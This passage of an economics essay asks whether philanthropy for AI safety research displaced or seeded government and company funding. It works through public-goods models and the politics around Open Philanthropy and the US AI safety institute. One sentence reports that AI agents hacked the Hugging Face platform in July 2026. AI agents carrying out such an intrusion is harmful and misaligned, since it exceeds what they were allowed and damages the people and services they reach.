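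The total falls here because the actor who cares most went first. If the government goes first, it gives nothing and the foundation pays $100 million, just as when they choose at the same time. Varian therefore advises anyone who wants as much of the public good as possible to let the actor who cares less go first.

Open Philanthropy did pay, perhaps because it expected little from governments. Karnofsky saw constraints on them in 2016 that, in the model, would mean a low stand-alone amount. If Open Philanthropy believed that governments would spend less than about 37% of what it would spend alone, it was right to pay.

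Alternatively, the foundation may have been unable to make a refusal believable. It had announced that AI risk was a priority, and it published its grants, so an official could see that the work would go on without public money. A foundation that thinks the danger is urgent also harms its own cause by carrying out the threat, since the research is not being done while it waits for a government to act. If nobody believes the refusal, the game goes back to the version in which everyone chooses at once, and the foundation pays however much the government would have spent.

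Uncertainty about government funding makes the foundation's giving even weaker evidence of what it believed. Suppose it doesn't know whether the government would spend $60 million or $5 million. To maximize its expected payoff, it should still pay the full $100 million unless it thinks the chance of the larger sum is above about 73%. Between about 73% and 86%, it should give about $27 million or less as insurance against being wrong, and above that it should give nothing. So a foundation that paid for everything might have thought it more likely than not that a government would step in, and paid anyway because the alternative was a field with almost no money.

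These percentages depend on the logarithm and the sums in the example, and real people are less ruthless than the players in the model. *Sequential versus Simultaneous Contributions to Public Goods* (Gächter, Nosenzo and colleagues, 2009) tested Varian's game on 192 student volunteers from the University of Nottingham, who played for money in pairs. In one version, the keener player had a stand-alone amount of 15 tokens and the other player 6. In theory, a keener player who moved first would give nothing and leave the other to give 6. The keener players actually gave 7.7 tokens on average and the others gave 2.5. Their total of 10.2 was still lower than the 14.3 that pairs gave when they chose at the same time, so moving in turn reduced total giving, as Varian had predicted.

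But refusing to pay did not work as a strategy. In three of the four versions where players took turns, the second player gave less than the most profitable amount in 30% of games, often after the first player had given two tokens or fewer. These second players seem to have been willing to lose money to punish the first player for giving so little. Keener players earned slightly less when they moved first than when they moved second. A finance ministry is unlikely to resent a foundation for failing to fund research, so the punishment may not carry over. But a foundation that steps back probably still cannot count on the next actor to give as much as it would if it were the only funder.

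Sharing the cost is a less drastic option. *Bergstrom, Blume, and Varian* (Faias, Moreno-García and Myles, 2020), a review of work on the model, describes Varian's result that two contributors can both benefit from subsidising each other's spending. In the example, the foundation could offer to cover slightly more than 40% of whatever the government spends. Research would then cost the government just under 60 cents on the dollar, so it would want a total of just over $100 million, about the same as before. The government would pay $60 million of that and the foundation just over $40 million.

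A government that was sure the foundation would pay for everything anyway would turn this offer down, so the foundation would still need to make its refusal to pay believable. But the offer could help reveal how much a government would have spent on its own, which gifts alone cannot do. A government that would have spent $5 million would want only about $8 million of research at the subsidised price and would leave the rest to the foundation, so its response would distinguish it from a government that had been ready to spend $60 million.

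### Limited budgets

The simplest version of the model usually overstates how complete crowding out is, because it assumes a saved dollar is worth the same to an actor however much money the actor already has. Suppose instead that each actor has a fixed budget and that safety research and everything else it buys are what economists call normal goods, meaning it would want more of both if it were richer. When somebody else pays for research, the actor is in effect richer, and it spends only part of that gain on other things.

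To see the difference, give the foundation a budget of $200 million, the government agency $120 million and the company $60 million. Each wants research to account for half of its resources, counting research paid for by others as part of those resources. Their stand-alone amounts are still 100, 60 and 30. But a dollar from others now reduces an actor's own gift by 50 cents instead of a dollar:

foundation's gift = 100 − ½ × government's gift

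government's gift = 60 − ½ × foundation's gift

In the solution, the foundation gives about $93 million, the government gives about $13 million, and the company still gives nothing. Without the foundation, the government would give $60 million, so the foundation's gift crowds out about $47 million of government funding, or about half the size of the gift.

Each actor has a stopping point, the amount others must give before it gives nothing. In the simplest version this is its stand-alone amount, but with limited budgets it is higher. Here the government would stop only if the others gave $120 million, and the company only if they gave $60 million. Andreoni and McGuire (1993), in *Identifying the free riders*, developed a quick way to find out who will contribute in a large group. They rank actors from the highest stopping point to the lowest, then work down the list until they reach one that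 would stop because those above it already give enough. That actor and everyone below it free-ride. An actor's stopping point depends on both its wealth and its tastes, so a rich government with little interest can rank below a much poorer foundation.

Limited budgets probably reduce crowding out less for national governments than for other funders. Saving $60 million barely changes a treasury's budget of trillions of dollars, so the government's gift should fall by nearly a dollar for each dollar a foundation gives. A research council that has to divide a fixed grant among several subjects is closer to the example.

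Warr used the version with limited budgets to prove that moving money from one contributor to another can leave total spending on research unchanged. If $10 million moves from the foundation's budget to the government's, the foundation's gift falls by $10 million, to about $83 million, and the government's rises by the same amount, to about $23 million. The total remains about $107 million, and neither of them changes what it spends on anything else. Economists call this neutrality, and it holds even if the contributors have very different tastes.

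Redistributing income among contributors does not change the total supply of a public good. In equilibrium, each contributor's private spending depends only on prices and on that total. When their budgets are added together, their combined income must equal the cost of the public good plus all their private spending, and the way the income is divided does not appear in that equation. *Twenty surprising years of BBV* (Andreoni and Kanbur, 2007), an introduction to a journal issue celebrating the paper by Bergstrom, Blume and Varian, mentions that donors' gifts therefore fall by the full amount of any tax a government charges them to pay for something they were already funding.

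Warr's proof of neutrality applies only when there is a single public good, everyone who gains or loses money contributes to it, and nobody loses more than they were giving. *Income Redistribution and Public Good Provision*, a laboratory test, found that unexpected transfers within a group left total giving unchanged, although individuals adjusted their gifts by less than the theory predicted.

The result no longer holds when money moves from people who give nothing to people who give. Faias and colleagues explain that such a transfer raises total contributions and, if there are enough non-contributors, can leave those who lost the money better off. This matters for AI safety because much of the field's new philanthropic money comes from shares in AI companies. Transferring those shares to a foundation should increase total funding if they belonged to investors who would never have funded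 safety research, but should make little difference if they belonged to another safety donor.

Existing contributors may still offset part of any increase. Cornes and Hartley (2003), in *Aggregative Public Good Games*, calculate that if ten identical contributors would each put half of any extra resources into the good, giving the group an extra dollar raises total contributions by only about nine cents. The increase is small because each contributor cuts back when the others give more.

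### Other reasons to give

The model predicts ordinary charity poorly. In *Privately provided public goods in a large economy*, Andreoni (1988) found that, in the model, the fraction of people who give shrinks towards zero as the population grows, because almost everyone can rely on somebody richer or keener to give. Yet almost 70% of American households reported giving to charity in the mid-2000s (Andreoni, 2007, *Charitable Giving*). Bernheim (1986) also concluded that it was untenable to assume that people care about their own gifts only because of their effect on the total.

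*Impure altruism and donations to public goods* (Andreoni, 1990) adds another motive, the satisfaction people get from the act of giving, which Andreoni called a warm glow. Another person's gift cannot provide that satisfaction, so it only partly substitutes for one's own, and crowding out is incomplete. It also matters who has the money, because moving it towards more altruistic people increases the total given.

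Governments and companies have their own reasons to fund safety research, apart from adding to the shared stock of research. A minister may want a national institute that can test AI models in secret and advise the cabinet, and a foundation's grant to a university cannot provide that. Suppose that $20 million of the government's $60 million pays for such work, and that the work also adds to the shared stock. The government will spend that $20 million whatever the foundation does. In the simplest version of the model, the foundation then gives $80 million to bring the total to $100 million, and crowds out $40 million of government money instead of $60 million. AI companies also have private reasons to spend, because safety work has commercial benefits.

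Warm glow is probably weaker among these foundations than in most of philanthropy, because many of the field's donors belong to the effective altruism movement. A donor who strictly tries to do the most good cares about total funding, and should be glad to stop paying if someone else will take over. People in Warr's model behave much like this, so the model may describe these donors better than it describes households giving to their local church.

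### How well the model fits AI safety

The model fits several features of the field's first decade. One donor supplied most of the philanthropic money, while far richer governments spent little. Nearly everyone alive would benefit from a lower risk of disaster, but only a tiny fraction gave anything. This matches Andreoni's result for large populations much more closely than ordinary charity does. But the field's obscurity might also explain the pattern, since most people had never heard of the research and so cannot have been relying on Open Philanthropy to fund it.

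Donors also reacted to one another roughly as the model predicts. After Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024, for example, Tallinn's fund made up only part of the loss. In the simplest version of the model, when a field loses its main donor, funding falls to the largest amount any remaining donor would give alone, so a partial recovery is expected.

The more complicated versions are needed to explain why the field has never had a single funder, even among philanthropists. Limited budgets, private benefits and differences in funders' specialities could each be a reason. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Public Goods*, a set of lecture notes, adds that when there are many public goods, a donor who is small compared with total spending should give only to the one where an extra dollar does the most good. AI safety research consists of many such goods, from theoretical work on alignment to tests for hacking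 ability, so a foundation might crowd out a lot of other funding in one area and none in another.

The model also assumes that the foundation spends its full stand-alone amount, but Open Philanthropy's slow technical grantmaking suggests it might not. Suppose the foundation in the example intends to spend $100 million but manages only $50 million. If the government knew this, it would add $10 million to reach its preferred total of $60 million. If it believed the foundation was spending the full amount, it would add nothing, and the total would stay at $50 million, which is $10 million less than if the foundation had never existed.

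Some safety problems depend on whoever does the least, rather than on everyone's total spending. Varian compares these weakest-link cases to a city wall that is only as good as its lowest point. The actor with the lowest ratio of benefit to cost determines the outcome, and nobody can free-ride, because one party's effort cannot make up for another's neglect. Published research does add up, whoever pays for it, but applying it is more like the wall, since one careless developer could cause a catastrophe however much the others have spent. A foundation can pay to discover a safety technique, but this does little to replace a company's spending on using it.

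The most serious limitation is that the model holds valuations fixed. It therefore predicts that if a government decides to spend an extra $20 million, a foundation that is also paying will cut its own gift by up to $20 million. But public and philanthropic spending have grown together, probably because AI's rapid progress raised everyone's valuations. Foundations may also have changed other funders' valuations. If research that a foundation paid for in 2018 later convinced a government of the danger, the government's stand-alone amount might have risen from $5 million to $120 million. In the simplest version of the model, the government would then pay for everything and the foundation could stop.

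## The case that philanthropy deterred governments and companies

In the voluntary contribution model, a foundation can displace public money by valuing the research more than anyone else does. The case against the AI safety donors also includes other possible effects. Officials and executives may have thought the field already had enough money, or trusted the donors to fill any gap. The donors may have hired the people governments needed. They may also have made the subject politically awkward to support, and this last charge has the longest public record.

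### A field that seemed to have a funder

A budget official choosing between research fields looks for places where extra money will make a difference. A field that a billionaire already funds seems to need money less than one without such a donor, even to an official who knows nothing about the research.

Staffing in Washington is close to a direct example of philanthropy deterring government funding. In October 2023 Politico published *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, an investigation of Open Philanthropy's influence on AI policy. It reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for more than a dozen AI specialists to work in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks, through a nonprofit called the Horizon Institute for Public Service. A 1970 law lets nonprofits cover such salaries. An office that gets a specialist for free has less reason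 to request money to hire one.

Horizon's director, Remco Zwetsloot, replied that government offices should have their own permanent experts and that he hoped such fellowships would one day be unnecessary. Both supporters and critics of the network attribute its growth to a severe shortage of technical staff in Washington, so many of these offices might have had no specialist without the network. The Senate Commerce Committee later hired its fellow full-time, so the free post did lead to a paid one there, though this is only one case.

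Companies may also have relied on groups that donors had funded. After AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform for AI developers, in July 2026, OpenAI brought in two main outside groups to analyse the breach. One was Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving had helped to start and had given $36 million the previous November, according to Smith (2026), in *Coefficient Giving’s CEO on Silicon Valley $40 billion philanthropy boom*. Berger told Smith that this kind of safety infrastructure would clearly not exist without philanthropy.

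But OpenAI could hardly have built a substitute, because people would have had less reason to trust investigators set up by the company they were investigating. Berger similarly said that you don't necessarily want companies regulating themselves. The episode shows that a company benefited from philanthropy, but not that it would otherwise have paid.

Better evidence would be a budget document or company memo that gave existing philanthropy as a reason to spend less. The officials and lawmakers in the disputes described below had other objections, such as the quality of the research, conflicts of interest, the race with China and disbelief in the danger. OpenAI has urged policymakers to give more money and support to the US government's testing institute, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). A company that thought donors were already providing enough would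 have little reason to do this, although it can ask for public money without spending any of its own.

The donors have done little to suggest that the field has enough funding. In October 2025 Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, estimated that philanthropists were spending about 20 times as much on climate change as on AI safety and security, and asked other funders to join it.

Britain's spending also counts against the argument. Its institute has about eight times the budget of the US institute, which gets $10 million a year. Philanthropy might explain the lower US spending, since the US has the largest donors and their money could have made public funding seem unnecessary. But Britain spent much more even though, as Politico reported in 2023, researchers affiliated with effective altruism, the movement closest to Open Philanthropy, largely dominated its efforts to regulate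 advanced AI.

### A donor who cannot walk away

Even an official who knows that the field needs more money may wait if a donor seems certain to provide it. The economist James Buchanan described this problem in 1975 and called it the Samaritan's dilemma. The Samaritan would rather help someone than not, whether or not that person works, but would most like to help someone who works. The other person does best by accepting the help and staying idle. The Samaritan could threaten to stop helping, but nobody believes the threat because carrying it out would hurt the Samaritan too.

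A foundation that thinks AI could cause a catastrophe is in much the same position, and delay makes its threat even harder to believe. In the earlier example, with stand-alone amounts of $100 million and $60 million, suppose the foundation stops paying and the field has to survive on $5 million a year until the government acts. On the same assumptions as before, the foundation loses about four times as much in each year of waiting as it gains in each year after the government takes over. It would take about twelve years to make up for a three-year wait, which is too long for a donor who expects powerful AI within a few years.

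Berger's 2026 remarks to Smith fit the pattern. He said philanthropy had a large role in funding public goods before governments were ready to regulate. That may be sensible, but it also reassures governments that someone else will fund these goods if they are slow to act.

In practice, though, the donors have not filled funding gaps so reliably. A government paying attention would have seen from Good Ventures' withdrawals in 2024 and Open Philanthropy's slowness on technical research that gaps could stay open.

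Coefficient Giving also sometimes ties its funding to what other donors give, which is milder than refusing to pay. Many of its leading grantees want only a minority of their money to come from any one source, so Coefficient Giving says that a dollar from another funder can lead Good Ventures to give roughly a dollar more. Coefficient Giving has occasionally made formal offers to match other gifts one for one. A grantee that finds no other backer then gets less, and the other backer knows that its gift makes a difference. But these offers are mainly for philanthropists, and the published invitation is to people giving more than $250,000 a year. They reduce free-riding among donors but do little to stop a government from waiting for donors to act.

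The dilemma also arises only if the government knows about the donors. In 2023 critics complained that lawmakers did not know who was paying for the advice they received. Suresh Venkatasubramanian, a computer scientist at Brown University who had worked on the White House's Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights, called the network "all kind of hidden". Lawmakers who had never noticed the donors could not have been counting on them. Officials could have looked up the grants in a public database, but the dilemma probably had little effect before AI safety became a national issue.

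### Hiring the same people

Donors could also reduce how much research governments get for the same spending, because the number of people who can do this research is limited in the short run. Suppose there are 200 such researchers, and that donors and a government each have $20 million for salaries. If everyone finds work and pay adjusts to the money available, each researcher earns $200,000 and the government employs 100. If the donors double their budget, pay rises to $300,000 and the government can afford only 67, a third fewer than before.

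Some of the evidence fits this argument. Berger acknowledged that government safety institutes have had trouble keeping staff. Geoffrey Irving, who leads Resolution, used to be the British institute's chief scientist. Jason Matheny and Jeff Alstott worked on technology policy in the Biden White House and then moved to RAND, a think tank. Open Philanthropy gave RAND $15.5 million in spring 2023 for work on AI and biosecurity.

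People also move from donor-funded organizations into government. Before joining the White House, Matheny was the founding director of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which Open Philanthropy funded almost entirely. It gave CSET $55 million ahead of its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021. Without donor funding for such centers, the government might have had fewer specialists to recruit.

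The donors also pay to train people, which the example leaves out. For the government to keep its 100 researchers at the old salary, the supply would have to grow from 200 to 300. Coefficient Giving supports MATS, which pairs new researchers with experienced mentors and reports that 80% of its alumni go on to work in AI safety and security, some of them in the US government. BlueDot Impact, another grantee, has taught more than 4,500 people, including some who now work at the British institute. Although these figures don't show how many would have entered the field anyway, they suggest that donors have been adding to the supply of researchers as well as competing for it.

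AI companies recruit from the same pool, so a researcher who turns down a government job may not be going to a nonprofit. When someone leaves a state laboratory for a charity that publishes its findings, the government can still use those findings. But it loses work that only it can do, such as testing models with classified information, even if the total amount of research stays the same. The complaint about competition for staff is therefore more plausible for the institutes than for published research.

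### A suspect cause

The political argument starts from a different premise. Suppose a minister wants more safety research and knows that too little is being done, but public support for it would look like a favour to a controversial billionaire. Each dollar of public money then costs the minister more than a dollar, because it also brings political trouble. If *v* is the government's stand-alone amount, and the trouble is worth *c* dollars for each dollar spent, the most it will now spend is

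v / (1 + c)

A government that would have spent $60 million on the research would spend only $40 million if each dollar brought trouble it considered as bad as losing another 50 cents. It would still value the research as highly as before.

This differs from free-riding because a free-rider is happy for the donor's money to continue, while an official who fears the association may want the donor to leave. If the donor did leave, a free-rider would have a reason to start paying, but the official might remain suspicious for years, leaving the field without money from either the donor or the government.

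Coefficient Giving, the largest donor, accepts part of this premise. It says that a policy group's funding sources affect its standing and influence, and that groups on the right benefit from having recognisably right-of-centre funders. So in policy work, money from Good Ventures can't simply replace money from other funders.

The 2023 investigation showed how opponents could use Open Philanthropy's connections against it. Martin Heinrich, Mike Rounds and Todd Young, the three senators working most closely with the majority leader on AI legislation, each had a Horizon fellow in their office. Open Philanthropy also had close links to the companies that Congress was considering regulating. It had given OpenAI $30 million in 2017, and its head of AI policy grants, Luke Muehlhauser, sat on Anthropic's board. Dustin Moskovitz had invested in Anthropic, and Holden Karnofsky was married to its president,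 Daniela Amodei.

Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, feared that a focus on human extinction would distract Congress from bias, misinformation and other harms that AI was already causing. Raji also thought that requiring licences for advanced AI, which some grantees supported, would entrench the leading companies. Tim Stretton of the Project On Government Oversight called the fellowships a conflict of interest.

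The funders and grantees disputed most of this. Open Philanthropy's spokesman, Mike Levine, said it had played no active part in choosing, training or placing the fellows, and that strict rules would burden the richest AI companies most. Moskovitz promised to put any profit from Anthropic back into philanthropy. RAND and CSET said that funders did not control their conclusions, and Zwetsloot said that Horizon did not select fellows for their beliefs about long-term risk. Zwetsloot's answer was slightly oversimplified. A 2022 programme document had said that the programme would consider people who shared Open Philanthropy's interest in global catastrophes, although it also said that fellows need not hold any particular worldview.

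Muehlhauser has since defended quiet work of this kind in *lukeprog's quick takes*. He credits most concrete progress on the worst risks, arguably including the network of government safety institutes, to dozens of people who spent years working mostly behind the scenes. Such work may be effective, but it is easy to portray as secretive.

Two months after the investigation, members of Congress came close to applying the association argument to a particular grant. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal science agency, was setting up the American AI safety institute and considering a grant to RAND. In December 2023, six leaders of the House Science Committee, three from each party, wrote to NIST's director, according to the committee's *Science Committee Leaders Stress Importance of Diligence in NIST AI Safety Research* (2023). They told the agency to put scientific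 merit and transparency first, and to hold AI safety researchers to the same standards as other recipients of federal money.

*Congress warns science agency over AI grant to tech-linked think tank* quoted an anonymous AI policy professional who said many people wondered how RAND could take Open Philanthropy's money and now get the government's as well. This is the clearest sign that a donor's support could count against a grantee seeking public funds. NIST said it was exploring a competitive process for research partnerships, which would have affected the choice of recipients more than the total amount of funding.

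The attacks of 2025 were broader. In October the White House adviser David Sacks and Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, separately questioned the motives of safety groups. *Silicon Valley spooks the AI safety advocates* (Zeff, 2025) reports that some of those groups called this an attempt to intimidate critics. The next month, Sacks claimed that rich donors, whom he called a "Doomer Industrial Complex", had manufactured public distrust of AI. He cited a poll in which 83% of respondents in China, but only 39% in the United States, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms.

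Such a gap could have many causes besides philanthropy. *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike* (Roytburg, 2025) cites Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, who said that most people worried about cheating, bias and jobs rather than the dangers the billionaires talked about. Open Philanthropy replied that it supported nonpartisan work and saw enormous potential benefits in AI.

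By September 2026 effective altruism itself had become a target. After several AI leaders called for slower development, the Pentagon posted "Americanism, not effective altruism." Curi and Caputo obtained a memo circulating in the White House, which they reported in *Trump allies open new front on Anthropic CEO* (2026). A political adviser to Trump from outside the government wrote the memo, accusing the movement of building an "AI-doom pipeline" and of putting "shrimp over families", a reference to its interest in animal welfare. Crozier (2026), in *Anthropic allies are behind 'independent' groups ringing AI alarm bells*, made the related charge that Anthropic's allies backed groups warning about AI.

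Hostility also came from the left. In *The Sudden Return of Effective Altruism*, Gyauch-Lewis (2026) argued that Silicon Valley's elite embraced the movement because it helped justify their hoarding of wealth. A Democratic donor who had invested in an AI company told Curi and Caputo that the movement's beliefs were crazy and dangerous.

Zachary Robinson, who heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, conceded that its ideas were strange enough to be misread and that it could explain them better. He also said that global health had received much more of the movement's money than AI, according to eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026). Berger admitted that the label had many negative associations, but argued that philanthropy should support causes that have a strong ethical case but lack majority support. That is a good defence of the early grants,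 but it doesn't solve the political problem, because a legislature needs a majority to spend money.

### Hostility and public budgets

None of these attacks amounts to a cut in public spending. In January 2024, three months after Politico's investigation and a month after the letter to NIST, four senators asked for $10 million to set up the American institute. Nextgov's *Lawmakers request extra $10M for NIST AI research* (2024) names them as Heinrich, Rounds, Young and Maria Cantwell. The first three asked for this public money even after the news coverage of their Horizon fellows. In November 2026 the institute's allocation was still $10 million a year, which is a small budget but no less than the senators had requested, despite the attacks of the intervening years.

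The institute has lost people and independence instead. In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a former researcher at OpenAI and Anthropic, to run it. Burns left after four days. The administration pushed him out over his ties to Anthropic, according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*, but the department told Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, that it had decided to go in another direction. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned after a few months. The institute then stopped publishing its research, and by November its officials were informally reporting to the White House, as ABC News found.

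Burns's removal is only indirect evidence about philanthropy, because Anthropic had been his employer, not his donor. But critics often treat the company and the donors as one network. For example, the Washington Examiner's *Documents show how a tech-connected nonprofit shaped Biden-era AI policy* (2026) reported that Matheny had hired White House staff with ties to a nonprofit funded by a major investor in Anthropic. The donors' personal and financial links to the company made it easier for critics to make that charge.

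It is harder to explain why a budget never grew than why it shrank. The American institute might have received far more by 2026 if its cause had not become linked with a few rich liberals. But the Trump administration also had reasons to resist that were unrelated to who paid for the research. *How ‘Effective Altruism’ went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) explains that the administration feared falling behind China and worried that slower AI development would hurt the stock market. *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman* (Scribner, 2026) reports that Trump called the idea of an AI takeover a hoax. If he believes that, he would probably spend little on preventing one, whoever the donors were.

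The association argument applies better to politicians who do take the danger seriously, and some of them found another reason to support the work. In May 2025 the Republican chairman and the senior Democrat of the House China Committee (2025) urged the Commerce Department to expand the institute's role. They argued that national security required the United States to understand and predict China's progress in AI, which gave them a reason to support testing advanced models that was unrelated to effective altruism.

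## The case that philanthropy seeded the contributions of others

When Open Philanthropy took up AI safety, it expected others to join eventually. In 2016 Karnofsky wrote that if AI as consequential as the industrial revolution ever came close, many people would be intensely aware of its risks and would work to reduce them. Open Philanthropy meant its early grants to prepare for that moment. If the plan worked, some of what governments and companies later spent resulted from those grants.

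### The funders' own theory

Karnofsky wanted leading AI researchers to work on the risks, but thought their field gave them little reason to. His remedies included academic centres, workshops, and fellowships to train people who understood both AI and its dangers. He thought the money could be well spent even if none of the early research proved useful, because more technically trained people would be thinking about the problem. Open Philanthropy also contacted 35 researchers outside its usual circle, seeking out likely critics, and spoke to 25. Most had given the risks little thought but seemed generally supportive, although a few of the prominent researchers most likely to object declined to talk. Seed money should work best on researchers who, like most of those interviewed, have no settled view to defend.

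Karnofsky also admitted that the plan might turn out to be unnecessary. Several well-funded AI laboratories had expressed interest in reducing the risks, and they might end up pursuing essentially every useful line of research themselves.

In an essay on what it called hits-based giving, Open Philanthropy said it was willing to back projects with more than a 90% chance of failure if the possible gain was large enough. It expected many of its greatest successes, or hits, to come from changing social norms or the opinions of key decision-makers. Governments have much more money than foundations, so a grant that changes a minister's mind can redirect far more money than the foundation could ever spend. One of Open Philanthropy's models was Katharine McCormick, who paid for crucial early research on the contraceptive pill while controversy kept governments and other funders away.

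Muehlhauser (2017), in *Some Case Studies in Early Field Growth*, looked for precedents in other fields, chosen partly because they resembled AI safety. The obvious methods, such as paying for conferences, fellowships, professorships and research centres, had often worked. But fields differed greatly in how much of their growth came from these efforts rather than from outside events.

Bioethics, the case Muehlhauser studied most closely, needed both. In the 1960s and 1970s, heart transplants and scandals such as the Tuskegee syphilis experiment raised questions that most doctors did not want to spend time on. Foundations and a federal agency, the National Endowment for the Humanities, paid for institutes where philosophers and theologians could study them full-time. When government commissions and courts took up these questions, the new bioethicists were the recognised experts, and they shaped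 early laws and rulings. None of the 94 American medical schools that answered a 1972 survey required a course in medical ethics, but by 1984, 84% of schools did.

If AI safety followed the same course as bioethics, ChatGPT's release was the outside event, and the foundations had already funded many of the experts whom officials then called on. The parallel is imperfect, because public money supported bioethics almost from the start. Muehlhauser also thought that the funders of bioethics "got lucky" in how much they achieved. Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology did worse. Their advocates courted the public before doing much scientific work and disparaged scientists in neighbouring fields, which plausibly created enemies and stunted the growth of both fields.

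The political theorist Rob Reich also defends the idea that foundations should go first. In *Repugnant to the Very Idea of a Democratic Society?*, he argues that foundations give the rich a louder voice than other citizens, but can redeem themselves by experimenting with social policy over long periods. Marginal Revolution's *Rob Reich on philanthropy and what foundations are good for* (2013) quotes an essay in which Reich says that we should not routinely expect businesses or governments to take such risks. The essay also credits foundations with weakening government orthodoxy by letting people outside the state decide which public goods to provide.

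Foundations are free to experiment, but their experiments affect public spending only if governments take up the results. In *Funding Conventional Wisdom*, the education writer Diane Ravitch (2013) agreed that foundations' pilot projects had for many decades spurred governments to act. But she thought this had changed in education about twelve years earlier, when older funders such as Ford and Carnegie became less prominent. The case for seeding therefore depends on how a foundation's money might change what others do.

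### Projects with a minimum size

Some projects produce nothing until they reach a certain size. A secure testing laboratory, for example, needs a building, computers and a core staff before it can test any models. Such projects don't fit the basic model of voluntary giving, in which the first few million dollars matter most, so each gift leaves other actors with less reason to add their own. In 1998 Andreoni showed that giving to projects with such a threshold can get stuck at zero even when everyone would gain from completing them, and that a large enough first gift can solve the problem.

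Suppose a research centre costs $100 million and is worth $70 million to a foundation, $50 million to a government and $30 million to a company. Together they value it at $150 million, so it is worth building. But none of them would pay for it alone, so each is right to give nothing if it expects the others to give nothing.

Now the foundation commits $51 million. The government pays the remaining $49 million because the centre is worth $50 million to it. The foundation gains a net $19 million and the government a net $1 million, while the company gets its $30 million of benefit for free. Without the foundation the centre would not exist, because the government and the company together value it at $80 million, less than its $100 million cost. The foundation has therefore crowded in $49 million of public money.

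A smaller commitment from the foundation is less likely to get the centre finished. If the foundation offers between $20 million and $50 million, the government and the company could finish the centre together, but each would have to trust the other to pay. If it offers less than $20 million, they would not want to finish it.

The foundation's money has this effect only because nobody else would build the centre on their own. If the centre were worth $110 million to the government, it would have been willing to pay the whole $100 million cost, and the foundation's $51 million could have replaced public money.

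How the foundation commits its money also matters. Suppose it has already spent its $51 million on a half-finished building. Completing the centre would cost $49 million and is worth $70 million to the foundation, so it would rather pay the rest itself than abandon the site. A government that realises this can wait, and the foundation may end up paying $100 million for something worth $70 million to it. A pledge that lapses unless others raise the rest avoids this problem, because the foundation would then have to pay the full $100 million to go ahead alone, and the government can believe that it won't.

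*Seeds to Succeed* (Bracha, Menietti and Vesterlund, 2009) tested Andreoni's theory on students who played for money in pairs. Each player could buy up to ten units of a shared project, at a price that rose from 40 cents to $1.10 a unit. Each unit paid each player 50 cents, but only if the pair bought a minimum number of units. When the minimum was eight and the partners could not see each other's choices, a third of contributions were zero and 40% of pairs completed the project. When the second player could see what the first had bought, 76% of pairs completed it. The average contribution hardly changed, so the improvement came from better coordination.

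When a project needed at least six units, taking turns did not help. More than 80% of pairs succeeded either way, because many players who could not see their partner's choice bought all six units to be safe. When the first player bought only one of the six units, the second player let the project fail about 40% of the time. Seed money should therefore matter most for projects that are too expensive for anyone to risk paying for alone, and it should cover a fair share of the cost.

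Some AI safety work fits this description. A graduate student can start a useful project with a small grant, but a large laboratory needs more money. Even when a project needs a large sum, a foundation may provide enough for it to start without other funders, as Coefficient Giving did for Resolution.

Few scientists will leave a job to found an organisation that might never find a funder. Open Philanthropy found that showing interest in a cause, including a willingness to fund it, was a major reason it found opportunities there. Once such organisations exist, governments and companies can hire or copy them.

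### Large gifts as evidence of quality

An official who has never studied AI safety needs time and expert help to tell a promising laboratory from a useless one. A foundation that has already investigated could share its conclusion, but it benefits when the government gives more, so it has a reason to exaggerate. *Leadership Giving in Charitable Fund-Raising* (Andreoni, 2006) shows that a donor can make its judgment credible by giving so much that the gift would be a bad bargain if the project were mediocre.

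Suppose officials would give a laboratory $40 million of public money if they believed its research was good. That grant would be worth $12 million to the foundation if the research is mediocre and $35 million if it is good. Officials should ignore a press release from the foundation, because it costs almost nothing. But suppose the foundation makes a gift that leaves it $15 million worse off before the officials respond. If it knew the research was mediocre, it would lose $3 million overall, so officials can infer that the research is good.

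In Andreoni's model, the richest person makes this gift because they would miss the money least. The project ends up with more than it would have received if everyone had known its quality from the start. Paying for the others to investigate the project instead would not help, because the others would rather stay ignorant so that the leader has to make the oversized gift.

In Varian's model, the keenest donor can reduce total giving by moving first. Vesterlund (2002), in *The informational value of sequential fundraising*, points out that this result depends on the first donor being unable to give again. If a second gift is possible, announcing the first does not change the total when everyone knows what the project is worth, but it can raise giving to good projects when donors do not know. Potters, Sefton and Vesterlund (2003), in *After You*, similarly find that when only some donors know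 a project's value, total giving is higher if those donors go first, because the others copy them.

The argument is weaker for AI safety than for a new university building. In Andreoni's model, all donors have the same tastes, so the leader's gift reveals something about the project. Open Philanthropy cared unusually strongly about preventing a global catastrophe, so an official might have seen a large grant as a sign of that concern and learned little about the research. Its grants were also weaker evidence of a project's quality because it was willing to back projects that would probably fail.

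Donors with a similar outlook could learn more from one another. According to *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, the Future of Life Institute, which Musk had funded, helped win Karnofsky over to the cause. This led to Open Philanthropy's grant for the Center for Human-Compatible AI, which Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley. As a fellow philanthropist, Karnofsky was probably easier to persuade than a finance ministry would have been.

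The absence of a gift can also mislead people. In Andreoni's model, if the richest donor gives nothing, everyone else concludes that the project is low quality. Open Philanthropy was slow to fund technical research around 2024, but it would have been wrong to infer that the research was low quality.

### Changing what others believe

Grants can also change how much a government values the research, by funding measurements, forecasts and courses that affect how dangerous officials think AI is. In Jones's formula, doubling the perceived risk roughly doubles the share of income worth spending to reduce it, as long as that share is small.

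Persuasion does not always bring in money. In the earlier example, a foundation spends $100 million on research, and a government that would spend only $5 million alone gives nothing. Suppose new evidence raises the amount the government would spend alone to $60 million. In the simplest version of the model, it still gives nothing, because the foundation already provides more than the government wants. The government is now free-riding on a much larger scale, but the accounts would not show the change. With the limited budgets of the earlier example, the government would give about $13 million. It would give the full $60 million only if the foundation persuaded it and then stopped funding the research.

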